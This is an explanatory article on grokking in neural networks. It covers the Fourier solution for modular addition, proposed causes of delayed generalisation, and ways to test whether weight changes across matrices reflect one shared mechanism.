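# Does grokking reflect one mechanism shared across a network's parameters, and how can the claim be tested?

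## Grokking and the parts of a network where it is measured

Grokking is delayed generalisation in a neural network. The network fits its training examples early, but begins to get unseen examples right only after much more training on the same data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures error on the training examples. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described the effect, in small networks trained to complete tables of arithmetic. Later studies found that measurable properties of the weights, such as their rank or the curvature of the loss around them, change at about the time the network starts to generalise, and some papers call such changes universal. Whether these changes reflect one process throughout the network depends on what its parts are and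 what each of them does. Researchers understand this best for networks trained on addition modulo a prime.

### One run of modular addition

Modular addition works like a clock, adding *a* and *b* and subtracting *p* if the sum reaches *p*. With *p* = 113, 100 plus 50 makes 37, and the full table of sums has 113 × 113 = 12,769 cells. In the main run of *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), the network trained on 30% of the cells, about 3,800 pairs, and was tested on the rest. Each number enters as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. Power and colleagues compare the task to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku from the cells already given. A network that merely stores its training pairs has no basis for filling a blank and will be right about once in 113 tries.

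Memorisation took about 1,400 steps, each using the whole training set. Test accuracy stayed low for thousands more steps, then climbed to nearly 100% after around 10,000 steps. Four more runs from different random starting weights gave curves of the same shape, although the late rise came at different times.

The plateau can be far longer than this. On division modulo 97, with half the table used for training, Power and colleagues saw near-perfect training accuracy in under 1,000 steps, but comparable test accuracy only after close to a million. The delay also grows steeply as the training data shrinks. When they trained on 25 to 30% of the table for composing permutations, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rise together and grokking does not occur. In a later comment on Nanda and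 Lieberum's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), Nanda called grokking a fragile state that appears only when the settings are just right. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) also reports it in Gaussian processes and linear regression.

A working definition of grokking needs thresholds. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) count a run as grokking if training and test accuracy both pass 90% within 100,000 steps, and test accuracy does so at least 1,000 steps after training accuracy. They count a run that passes 90% only on the training data as memorisation. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) puts the onset of grokking at the first logged step with test accuracy of at least 95%. From here on, "onset" means the first step at which test accuracy passes a stated threshold.

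### The parts and their symbols

The network in the main run is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture used in language models. It reads three symbols, *a*, *b* and "=", and holds a vector of 128 numbers at each of the three positions. Four attention heads copy information from the positions of *a* and *b* to that of "=". A multilayer perceptron (MLP), made of 512 hidden units that output zero for any negative input, then transforms the result. The last matrix turns it into 113 scores, or logits, one for each candidate answer, and the network's answer is the candidate with the highest score.

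| Part | Symbol | Size | Role in modular addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $W_E$ | 128 × 113 | Gives each number its vector |
| Query and key | $W_Q$, $W_K$ | 32 × 128 each, per head | Set how much "=" draws on *a* and how much on *b* |
| Value and output | $W_V$, $W_O$ | 32 × 128 and 128 × 32, per head | Set what content passes to "=" |
| MLP input | $W_{in}$ | 512 × 128 | Feeds the hidden units, which help to combine *a* with *b* |
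| MLP output | $W_{out}$ | 128 × 512 | Writes the units' activity back into 128 numbers |
| Unembedding | $W_U$ | 113 × 128 | Scores each candidate answer |

Together these matrices hold about 225,000 weights. Several of them affect the output only through their product with another matrix. Nanda and colleagues found that ignoring the direct path around the MLP did not reduce accuracy, so $W_{out}$ and $W_U$ can be treated as acting only through their product, the neuron-logit map $W_L = W_U W_{out}$. The query and key matrices also act only through their product. A measurement of $W_{out}$ alone can therefore detect a change that $W_U$ cancels and that has no effect on the network's answers.

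Many grokking studies use an even simpler network, a two-layer MLP without attention. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) uses one whose first matrix, $W_1$, gives each hidden unit one weight for every possible value of *a* and one for every possible value of *b*. The unit squares the sum of the two weights that the input selects. The second matrix, $W_2$, adds up the units' outputs into a score for each candidate answer.

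### Weight decay, singular values and directions

Weight decay shrinks every weight steadily towards zero during training. Most grokking experiments apply it through AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to that weight) by its recent size and applies the decay separately:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\hat{g} - \eta\lambda w$$

Here $\hat{g}$ is the rescaled gradient, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. In the main run $\eta$ was 0.001 and $\lambda$ was 1, so decay alone multiplied each weight by 0.999 at every step. Without gradient updates, a weight would halve in about 690 steps and be close to zero after 8,000. Weights that remain well away from zero after a plateau of that length do so because gradient updates keep offsetting the decay.

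Singular values describe how strongly a matrix acts along its different directions. Take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix *M* with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends the vector (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. These vectors give its singular directions, with singular values 3 and 1. Deleting the weaker direction leaves a matrix whose four entries are all 1.5, which still sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) but sends (1, −1) to zero. A large matrix can have low rank in the sense that a few directions account for nearly all of its effect, and measures such as effective rank estimate how many. Uniform decay does not lower such a measure. If every entry of *M* shrinks by a tenth, the singular values become 2.7 and 0.9, and their ratio stays at three to one. Effective rank falls only when the gradient maintains some directions better than others.

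A direction in weight space can combine small changes in all of a network's matrices, unlike a singular direction, which belongs to one matrix. The entries of *M*, written as a list, are the point (2, 1, 1, 2) in a four-dimensional space, and a training step that raises both diagonal entries equally moves that point along (1, 0, 0, 1). The weights of the transformer above are a point in a space of about 225,000 dimensions, and its training run is a path through that space.

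### The Fourier solution

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained transformer places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. For a frequency *k*, with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, the computation runs as follows.

1. The embedding represents *a* by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and *b* in the same way.
2. Attention and the MLP multiply these waves and so obtain the cosine and sine of the summed angle, $w_k(a+b)$. This works by a school identity: the cosine of a sum of two angles is the product of their cosines minus the product of their sines. A similar identity gives the sine.
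3. $W_L$ combines them into $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ for each candidate *c*. This is largest when *c* equals *a* + *b* modulo 113.

One frequency is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. At *k* = 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. At *k* = 35, the same candidate scores −0.990, so adding the two waves gives it a much lower total than the correct answer. The network learned five frequencies in the main run and three or four, mostly different ones, with each of four other random seeds.

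The same few frequencies appear throughout the network. $W_E$ has appreciable weight at only six, five of which the later parts use. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely follow a single one of the five. $W_L$ could have up to 113 independent directions, but ten of them, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce it with an error below 0.55% of its norm. Consistent with this, restricting the hidden units' activity to those ten directions halved the test loss, and deleting the ten made the network worse than uniform guessing. No single matrix contains the algorithm, since the waves in $W_E$ are useful only if $W_L$ uses the same frequencies. Parts of the same type can also function differently. Two of the four attention heads multiply waves, while the other two only amplify the embedding.

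The two-layer MLP arrives at the same idea by another route, and Gromov wrote its weights down in closed form. Hidden unit *k* computes

$$\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}a + \varphi_1\right) + \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}b + \varphi_2\right)\right]^2$$

Expanding the square gives, among other terms, a wave in *a* + *b* with phase $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2$. $W_2$ multiplies this by a wave in *c* with phase $\varphi_3$. If $\varphi_3 = \varphi_1 + \varphi_2$, the phases cancel and every unit adds to the score of the right answer. The other terms keep random phases and average out when the layer is wide. Both plain gradient descent and AdamW produce weights close to this formula.

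He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, confirmed the pattern in a network with 512 hidden units trained on the full addition table for *p* = 23. Each unit held one frequency, and together the units covered all 11 possible frequencies. Eleven frequencies span 22 of the 23 output directions, so the output matrix has almost full rank. In the transformer, the output matrix spans roughly ten of 113 directions. The Fourier solution therefore does not require a low-rank output matrix, although some networks that use it have one.

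To see when the solution forms, Nanda and colleagues computed two measures at saved checkpoints of the run, using the five frequencies found in the final network. Restricted loss is the loss when only those frequencies are kept in the logits, and excluded loss is the training loss when they are removed. Removing them has little effect on a memorised table, which is spread over many frequencies, but it breaks the Fourier solution. The run divides into three phases.

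- **Memorisation (steps 0 to 1,400).** Training loss and excluded loss fall together and restricted loss stays high. The network fits its data without the final frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400).** Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, although training and test loss are flat. The sum of squared weights declines smoothly.
- **Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000).** Test loss drops suddenly, the sum of squared weights drops sharply, and $W_E$ and $W_L$ concentrate on fewer frequencies.

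The jump in test accuracy therefore comes after the network has built the circuit that generalises, when weight decay removes what remains of the memorised solution. A result on two-layer networks is consistent with this. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that the phase relation $\varphi_3 = \varphi_1 + \varphi_2$ largely holds even in networks that heavy label noise prevented from generalising. An idealised network built from the phases of such models reached 95.8% accuracy, while the models themselves reached 0.40%.

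The phase boundaries are drawn in hindsight. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Researchers can use these measures to date the growth of a known circuit, but Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when a run would grok. He and colleagues divide training differently, into memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation, with weight decay pruning and refining the waves.

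### Proposed causes of the delay

The Fourier solution explains what the network ends up computing, but not why it takes so long to get there. The shape of the learning curve is not enough to identify the cause of the delay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) solves a small model in which initialisation, signal strength, weight decay and sample size produce similar curves through distinct mechanisms.

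**Weight norm.** The norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argue that solutions which generalise lie near a particular norm $w_c$, while solutions that only fit the training data exist at any larger norm. A network that starts at a large norm $w_0$ fits the data quickly, and then weight decay of strength $\gamma$ shrinks the norm roughly as $e^{-\gamma t}$. The norm reaches $w_c$ after a time of about $\ln(w_0/w_c)/\gamma$, so halving the decay should double the delay. This relationship held over about two orders of magnitude in a transformer like the one above, and training at a constant, smaller norm almost removed the delay. The explanation depends on the norm of all the weights together, not on that of any particular matrix. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) also describes fast fitting followed by slow minimisation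 of the norm. In some counterexamples the norm grows, and *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) defends a causal role for the norm but does not claim that this role is universal.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that grokking involves two families of circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm. The memorising circuit forms faster but needs more norm with every additional training example, while the norm needed by the generalising circuit stays constant. Above a critical dataset size, weight decay therefore shifts norm from the memorising circuit to the generalising one, and test accuracy rises late. Varma and colleagues used the theory to predict that a network that has grokked would return to memorising if training continued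 on a small enough dataset, and then observed this. The theory explains grokking in terms of circuits, which may share the same weight matrices, so it does not place grokking in a particular part of the network.

**From lazy to rich learning.** In lazy training the weights move so little that the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting point $w_0$:

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

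A lazy network fits the data with the features it started with, whereas rich training changes those features. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that grokking occurs when a network's initial features suit the task badly and its training starts lazy and turns rich late. Multiplying the output by a large constant makes a network lazier, and by tuning that constant alone they could make grokking fade continuously in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues. They also obtained grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, while the weight norm rose. Laziness is a property of the whole network, but in their simplest example grokking persisted with the output weights fixed at 1, so training the first layer alone was enough to produce it there.

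**Slow embeddings.** *Towards Understanding Grokking* does single out one part of the network, the embedding. Liu and colleagues call everything after it the decoder. If the decoder learns fast and the embedding slowly, the decoder memorises arbitrary vectors before they acquire any useful arrangement. In a transformer that learned addition modulo 53, a two-dimensional projection of the embedding showed no structure when the network fitted only its training data, and a circle by the time it generalised perfectly. Liu and colleagues caution that a projection can miss structure that is already present, and some did appear at initialisation when they projected the starting embeddings onto the final axes. They also tracked the entropy of the embedding's variance across directions, which is closely related to effective rank, and found that it rose until generalisation and then fell steeply.

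## What "a mechanism shared across parameters" can mean

Papers on grokking apply the word "universal" to different findings. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, uses it for two. One is that the curvature of the loss lay almost entirely outside the few directions along which the weights moved. The other is that every grokking run traced a loop when Xu plotted the gap between the two largest singular values of the attention matrices against how far the query and key matrices fail to commute. Both findings concern agreement between runs, and neither means that all parts of a network behave alike. In the same experiments, the failure to commute was 1.5 to 2.4 times as strong in the bottom layer as in the top one.

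The thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the drop in validation loss coincides with the "simultaneous discovery of low-rank solutions across all weight matrices" in modular arithmetic and image classification. This combines at least three claims, each of which could be true without the others: all the matrices change, they change together, and the pattern holds across tasks.

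### Five separate claims

Four terms help distinguish the claims. A *parameter subset* is any chosen part of the weights, such as a matrix, a layer, an attention head or a random sample of coordinates. A *signature* is a measurable change that accompanies grokking, such as a fall in effective rank. A *mechanism* is the causal process that produces the delayed generalisation. A *non-grokking control* is a run that fits its training data but does not generalise within its training budget.

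| Claim | Prediction | Observation that would refute it | What it does not imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Every parameter subset shows the signature | In runs that grok, the measure changes in each subset, and by more than in controls | A subset whose value stays flat, or moves no more than in controls | That the subsets change together or for the same reason |
| 2. All subsets change at the same time | The changes fall within a stated number of steps of one another, run after run | A subset that repeatedly changes outside that window | That the changes have a common cause |
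| 3. One cause drives all the changes | Blocking or advancing the cause blocks or advances the change in every subset | A subset that changes on its usual schedule after the cause has gone | That the changes coincide or look alike, since one cause can act at different speeds and in different ways |
| 4. The same holds in other architectures and tasks | Whichever earlier claim is at issue passes its test in the new system too | A system that groks but fails the test | That the cause is the same everywhere, if only the signature recurs |
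| 5. Different systems share critical exponents, the powers that set how a transition scales with system size | Measured exponents agree within their errors | Exponents that differ by more than their errors | Anything about which parts of a network change, or why |

Two studies report exceptions to the claim that every subset shows the signature. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* studied a transformer trained on addition modulo 97, and all the matrices it analysed ended far below full rank except the value matrix $W_V$. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, discusses a network from AlQuabeh and colleagues in which the embedding's rank stayed largely stable while the first layer's fell. That network trained under very weak weight decay, and Truong does not resolve the conflict with other results. With rank as the signature, the claim could still hold for most matrices, but not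 for all of them.

Whether the subsets change at the same time depends on how large a gap still counts as simultaneous. For the same transformer, *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* counted how many singular directions each matrix needs to keep the network's outputs within 10%. For $W_{in}$, $W_{out}$ and $W_U$, this count was halfway through its fall about 740 to 960 steps before the onset (95% test accuracy). The count for $W_E$ fell at the onset and kept falling afterwards. These gaps are several times the 250 steps between checkpoints, but small compared with the onset times, which ranged from 6,500 to 21,000 steps. A researcher who chooses the allowed gap after seeing such data could conclude either that the subsets change together or that they don't.

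In MLPs trained modulo 59, Truong found that the embedding's effective rank settled about 18,000 steps after test accuracy reached 90%, a lag about as long as the networks had taken to generalise. This contradicts the claim that low rank arrives with generalisation. But it does not show that the matrices change at different times, because the others could have settled equally late. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) compared parts of a network with each other. The last layer adapted quickly to the training data, while the representation built by all the earlier layers improved slowly and steadily.

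Testing whether grokking has a common cause requires a candidate cause that an experimenter can supply or withhold. For tasks such as modular addition, *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) attributes the delay in generalization to a search for a particular low-dimensional subspace of the network's representations. It computes that subspace from the task before training begins, then runs experiments that give the network the subspace, take it away, or intervene during training. Different random splits of the data changed the delay by tens of thousands of steps, yet the networks ended in the same subspace. Different matrices within a network could still reach that subspace at different times.

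Two results on other architectures appear to conflict, but they are compatible if architecture has little influence on whether and when a network groks and a large influence on the order of events inside it. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compared architectures under matched training settings and concluded that many apparent differences between them come from optimisation and regularisation. When Truong added layer normalisation (which rescales activations to a standard size) to a transformer and changed nothing else, the share of the embedding's compression complete by the time the network generalised fell from 0.87 to 0.25.

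Failing to find the signature in another system counts against generality only if that system really groks. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) found a consistent change in the shape of learned representations in modular arithmetic, but a much more diffuse one on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Chou and colleagues trace one well-known case of grokking on MNIST to an unusual training set-up that first degraded the network's representation, so the late rise in accuracy in that case may not be the phenomenon the claim is about.

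*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) reports evidence of a transition in one family of transformers but no stable universality class (a set of systems with the same critical exponents).

### Two networks with the same correlations

Suppose a hypothetical network has six weight matrices. In every run, the embedding matrix loses rank at a step $T_1$ between 8,000 and 20,000, depending on the random seed. Each of the other five loses rank about 200 steps later. Two causal arrangements could produce this pattern.

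In the first network the embedding drives the rest. The other matrices cannot compress until the embedding has settled on a few frequencies, so matrix *i* changes at

$$T_i = T_1 + 200 + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is random variation. In the second network a common pressure, such as weight decay, begins to prevail at step *P* and acts on all six matrices separately. The embedding responds at once and the others take longer:

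$$T_1 = P, \qquad T_i = P + 200 + \varepsilon_i$$

Replacing *P* with $T_1$ in the second description gives the first. If *P* varies across seeds in the same way as $T_1$, the two networks have the same correlations and average leads, however many seeds the researcher runs. The embedding changes first in both networks, so even if it changes first in every run, that does not identify it as the driver.

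Freezing the embedding at its step-5,000 values distinguishes the two networks. In the first, where the embedding drives the other five matrices, those matrices keep their high rank. In the second, where all the matrices respond to a common pressure, the other five still compress at their usual time. We can also do the reverse and install the embedding's final values at step 5,000. The other matrices then compress at about step 5,200 in the first network, but only once the common pressure acts in the second.

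In these tests, the experimenter has to measure the other matrices as well as test accuracy. Freezing the embedding could stop either network from generalising, because the Fourier solution needs a suitable embedding. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports that a frozen embedding suppresses grokking. This result alone shows only that the embedding has to learn, which both arrangements allow.

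The intervention must also change the proposed cause. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) withdrew an earlier claim that agreement between hidden units was a causal precursor of grokking, because the experiment behind it had never manipulated that agreement. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) did manipulate a signature, the commutator defect, which measures how much the weights after two gradient steps depend on the order of the two batches. The defect rises before generalisation, but raising it artificially had no effect on grokking.

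Researchers have proposed both arrangements. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for a driver. Its MLPs learned modular addition without a delay when they received the numbers directly, but generalised late when an embedding layer came first. However, removing the embedding also changes the input, because numbers fed in directly keep their order, which an embedding discards. The MLPs without embeddings also never generalised on modular multiplication. For a common pressure, Varma and colleagues propose that weight decay favours the more efficient circuit. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) similarly describes training after memorisation as a search for the smallest norm among solutions with zero loss. It adds that generalisation often depends on learning in specific components, so a pressure on all the weights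 may still have its decisive effect in one component.

A real network can also fall between the two. AlquBoj and colleagues point out that the embedding *E* and the first layer *W* enter the computation as a product, *WE*. If *G* is the gradient of the loss with respect to that product, then the gradient for *E* is $W^\top G$ and the gradient for *W* is $GE^\top$. Each matrix therefore affects how the other learns, and freezing either one would disturb both.

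### When one matrix dominates the total

Some signatures are totals over the whole network, which may not show where a change happened. Suppose the squared weights of a six-matrix network sum to 100, with 80 in one matrix and 4 in each of the other five. If the first matrix's sum halves while the others stay fixed, the total falls from 100 to 60.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large matrix | 80 | 40 | −50% |
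| Other five together | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| Whole network | 100 | 60 | −40% |

If one of six matrices shrinks and the other five stay the same, the sum of squared weights across all six can still fall by 40%, and a plot of that total will make the change look network-wide. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, the sum of squared weights drops sharply during cleanup, but we can't tell from this total how many matrices shrank.

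Random samples of coordinates do not solve the problem. A random tenth of the network's weights would start with a squared norm of about 10 and end with about 6. Every sample that large would show roughly the same 40% fall, because each would include part of the large matrix. A researcher could then report that all the subsets tested show the signature when only one matrix has it. Measuring each matrix separately, relative to its own starting value, would show which one has the signature.

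Totals can also hide changes that cancel. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, weights in the earlier layer decayed towards zero while those in the last layer grew to compensate. If such gains and losses are equal, the total stays flat while the network reorganises.

### From "they all change" to "they share a mechanism"

Suppose that a researcher has avoided these errors and finds that every matrix changes near the onset. The inference to a shared mechanism rests on three premises:

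1. Every part of the network changes at about the time of grokking.
2. The changes belong to grokking, and are not something that training produces anyway.
3. Parts without a shared mechanism would not change together.

The first premise can be tested by measurement, and the value matrix and the slow embeddings described above are reasons to doubt that it holds in general.

Testing the second premise requires controls that do not grok. In Xu's study of the commutator defect, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold even on the two of six tasks that never generalised. Growth alone is therefore not informative, but the defect's size is, because it was 10 to 1,000 times higher on the tasks that grokked. Effective rank also falls without grokking, though by less. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, the effective rank of $W_{in}$ fell by 60% after step 4,000 in transformers that grokked, and by 15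 to 23% in those that only memorised.

An early change is weak evidence for the same reason. Of the 180 transformers that Sivasankar trained, 179 grokked, and all 179 memorised their training sets first. In each task, memorisation preceded grokking by more, on average, than the signal under study did. So any quantity that changes while a network fits its training data will appear to predict generalisation.

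The third premise is the weakest. All the weights train on one loss, and each weight's gradient depends on the current values of the others. Parts of a network therefore cannot be independent, and we should expect them to change together to some extent under any hypothesis about grokking. In simple networks, we can calculate how much.

Take a network of ReLU layers without biases. Multiplying any one layer by a positive constant multiplies the output by the same constant, whichever layer it is. The loss *L* must then respond equally to the scale of every layer, which means that the inner product $\langle W_h, \partial L/\partial W_h\rangle$ has the same value for each layer *h*. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, a layer's squared norm changes at the rate

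$$\frac{d}{dt}\|W_h\|^2 = -2\left\langle W_h, \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_h}\right\rangle$$

The rate is therefore the same for all layers, and the difference between any two squared norms never changes. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved this for any differentiable loss. If one layer's squared norm grows by 5, so does every other layer's, even in a network that is memorising random labels. They proved a stronger result for consecutive layers with no nonlinearity between them. If such layers start with small weights, they keep nearly the same nonzero singular values, so their ranks must also rise and fall together. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, extended these conservation laws to attention layers and transformers.

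The laws are exact only for gradient flow without regularisation. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the difference between two layers' squared norms shrinks as $e^{-2\lambda t}$, so the layers become closer in size. In a two-layer ReLU network with squared norms of 80 and 20, as in the example with 80% of the norm in one matrix, gradient flow alone would keep the gap at 60, so the large layer could not shrink by itself. With weight decay, the gap can shrink to 20 while gradient updates hold the small layer steady. AdamW also breaks the exact relation because it rescales the gradients. For most grokking experiments, theory therefore predicts that the layers will move together to some degree, but not how much.

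This reply weakens the inference but does not support the opposite conclusion. Training on one loss is a common cause of every change in the network, including memorisation, so it cannot explain why some runs generalise late and others never do. A shared mechanism of grokking has to be narrower and differ between those runs. To test for one, researchers would first need to show that parameters move together more in grokking runs than in non-grokking controls with the same architecture and optimiser, and then intervene on the proposed cause.

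### Weak and strong universality of algorithms

Interpretability researchers use "universality" in another sense, for the idea that different networks learn the same features and circuits. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of this idea. Under *strong universality*, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under *weak universality*, models' solutions share common principles, but each model implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

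They tested both forms on group composition, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. Another task in the family uses the group $S_5$, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and the network has to work out the result of one rearrangement followed by another. The analysis relies on representations in the algebraic sense, where a representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to composing elements. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and each frequency of the Fourier solution is one representation. The general algorithm embeds *a* and *b* as $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each candidate *c* by the trace of $\rho(abc^{-1})$, which is largest when *c* = *ab*.

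MLPs and transformers trained on seven groups, with four seeds each, all implemented this algorithm, as weak universality predicts. The networks varied far more in which representations they learned. Over 50 seeds on $S_5$, most learned the one-dimensional "sign" representation and the four-dimensional "standard" representation, but others learned different ones or more of them. The order of learning also varied, and transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the evidence supports weak universality and contradicts strong universality. Even weak universality may have to allow for more than one algorithm. Sivasankar notes that Stander and colleagues (2024) described a different algorithm for permutation groups, and that Zhong and colleagues (2023) found different algorithms in different runs of one task.

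These results concern what networks have learned by the end of training, so they do not settle whether parameters change through a shared mechanism. Networks could all learn the same algorithm even if $W_E$ and $W_U$ changed thousands of steps apart. A network's matrices could also compress at the same time, even if different networks learned different algorithms. A test across seeds should therefore not require each network to learn the same frequencies or representations.

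One run on $S_5$ also shows how much the choice of parts affects whether they appear to change together. The network learned the sign representation at around epoch 250 and the standard representation at around epoch 50,000. Each appeared at roughly the same time in both embedding matrices and the unembedding, so the matrices changed together, even though the directions for the two representations within a matrix changed almost 50,000 epochs apart.

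## Choosing parameter subsets and a measure for each

Which weights are tracked, and what is measured for them, can change the answer. Xu trained two-layer transformers with about 290,000 weights on modular arithmetic and tracked the four attention matrices in each layer, which hold 131,072 of the weights, or 45%. In the runs that grokked, a single direction accounted for 68–83% of the variance in the path these matrices took through training. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) repeated the analysis on two language-like tasks and included the MLP weights. One direction then accounted for 70–85% of the variance in the attention matrices, but only 40–60% in the MLP matrices. On those tasks, tracking attention alone would have made the whole network's path look closer to one-dimensional than it was.

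### Ways to divide the weights

| Subset | What it can reveal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix | Which step of the computation changes | A neighbouring matrix may cancel the change |
| Layer | Whether early and late layers change differently | Mixes attention and MLP weights |
| Attention head | Whether heads with different roles change together | Each head has its own arbitrary coordinates |
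| Random coordinates | The average over the whole network | Cannot locate a change |
| Singular directions | How few directions carry a matrix's effect | The directions turn during training |
| Fourier components | How far a known solution has developed | Requires a task whose solution is known |

The architecture fixes the matrices, layers and heads, so a researcher can specify them before training. Finer divisions are safer because the researcher can combine separate measurements later but can't split a combined one. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, two attention heads multiply waves and the other two amplify the embedding. Averaging over the layer would mix these roles.

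A matrix can be divided into singular directions, ranked by strength. Researchers can keep the strongest *k* directions, delete the rest and test what the network can still do. This is informative only if the strong directions carry the computation. Mehendale and Chopra checked this in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* by comparing the strongest directions with random subspaces of the same size. Keeping the 89 strongest of the 128 directions in an MLP's first matrix gave 99.3% test accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a random subspace. In a transformer, keeping the strongest 8 to 13 directions of a matrix gave at least 99.7%, while random subspaces gave at most 12.5%.

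Singular directions also rotate during training. Around the onset, the MLP's 89 strongest directions overlapped the final 89 only slightly more than random directions would, with a mean cosine of 0.84 compared with 0.77. A curve for "the top directions" can therefore describe different directions at different checkpoints.

Fourier components avoid this problem because the task defines them and they stay fixed. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* extends them from modular addition to other groups. For each representation $\rho$ of a group *G*, it builds a projector, a matrix that extracts the part of the embedding belonging to that representation:

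$$P_\rho = \frac{d_\rho}{|G|}\,\sum_{h}\,\chi_\rho(h^{-1})\,T_h$$

The sum runs over all elements *h* of the group, $|G|$ is the number of elements, and $d_\rho$ is the size of the representation's matrices. $\chi_\rho(h^{-1})$ is the trace of the matrix for the inverse of *h*, and $T_h$ is the permutation that sends each element *x* to *hx*. For modular addition, the construction gives the cosine and sine of one frequency. For $S_5$, the group of rearrangements of five objects, the smallest subspace that supports the full solution has 16 of the embedding's 120 dimensions. A random embedding has about 16/120, or 13%, of its squared norm in that subspace. In 20 unmodified runs, the median share was 55% at the onset (95% test accuracy) and 91% at the end of training. Starting the embedding closer to the computed subspace shortened the delay, but starting it closer to a random subspace of the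 same size, as a control, did not.

Fourier measures can also rise in networks that never grok, and the result may depend on how the analyst reads the stored weights. In *Seeking an “Effective Loss” for Grokking in Modular Addition*, Chryseis Liu (2026) computed one phase-alignment score under two coordinate conventions. The two versions had a correlation of −0.99, so one tended to rise as the other fell. The plain norm of all the weights also tracked test accuracy more closely than the score did, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.85 respectively. A study that uses Fourier components should therefore fix the convention in advance and also report the norm.

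### Why random coordinates reveal little

In the six-matrix example, a large random sample of coordinates showed the same fall as the whole network, although only one matrix had changed. Sampling theory shows how closely such a sample must follow the total. Suppose the weights are roughly Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s^2$. A squared weight then has mean $s^2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s^2$. The average of *n* squared weights estimates the network-wide mean with a relative error of about

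$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,s^2/\sqrt{n}}{s^2} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

In a network of 290,000 weights, a random 1% contains 2,900, for which the formula gives an error of 2.6%. The sample's curve must therefore follow the whole network's curve to within about 3%.

Trained weights may have heavier tails than a Gaussian. The error is then $\sqrt{(\kappa-1)/n}$, where the kurtosis $\kappa$ measures how heavy the tails are and equals 3 for a Gaussian. With a kurtosis of 30, the error for the same sample is 10%. The sample's curve becomes noisier but still follows the network-wide average. Rank measures cannot be computed for such samples because scattered entries do not form a matrix.

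Random samples are still useful as a reference. If the mean squared weight of $W_E$ is much further from that of same-sized random samples than sampling error would explain, the embedding differs from the network as a whole.

### Changes that leave the function unchanged

A weight matrix can change without changing what the network computes. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights doubles its output. Halving its outgoing weights then restores the original result. The same holds for any positive factor *c*, which can differ between units. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys this and many similar symmetries.

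Weight decay affects the equivalent versions differently. It tends to bring the sizes of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights closer together, as it does for whole layers. This rebalancing alone can therefore change both $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ during a plateau.

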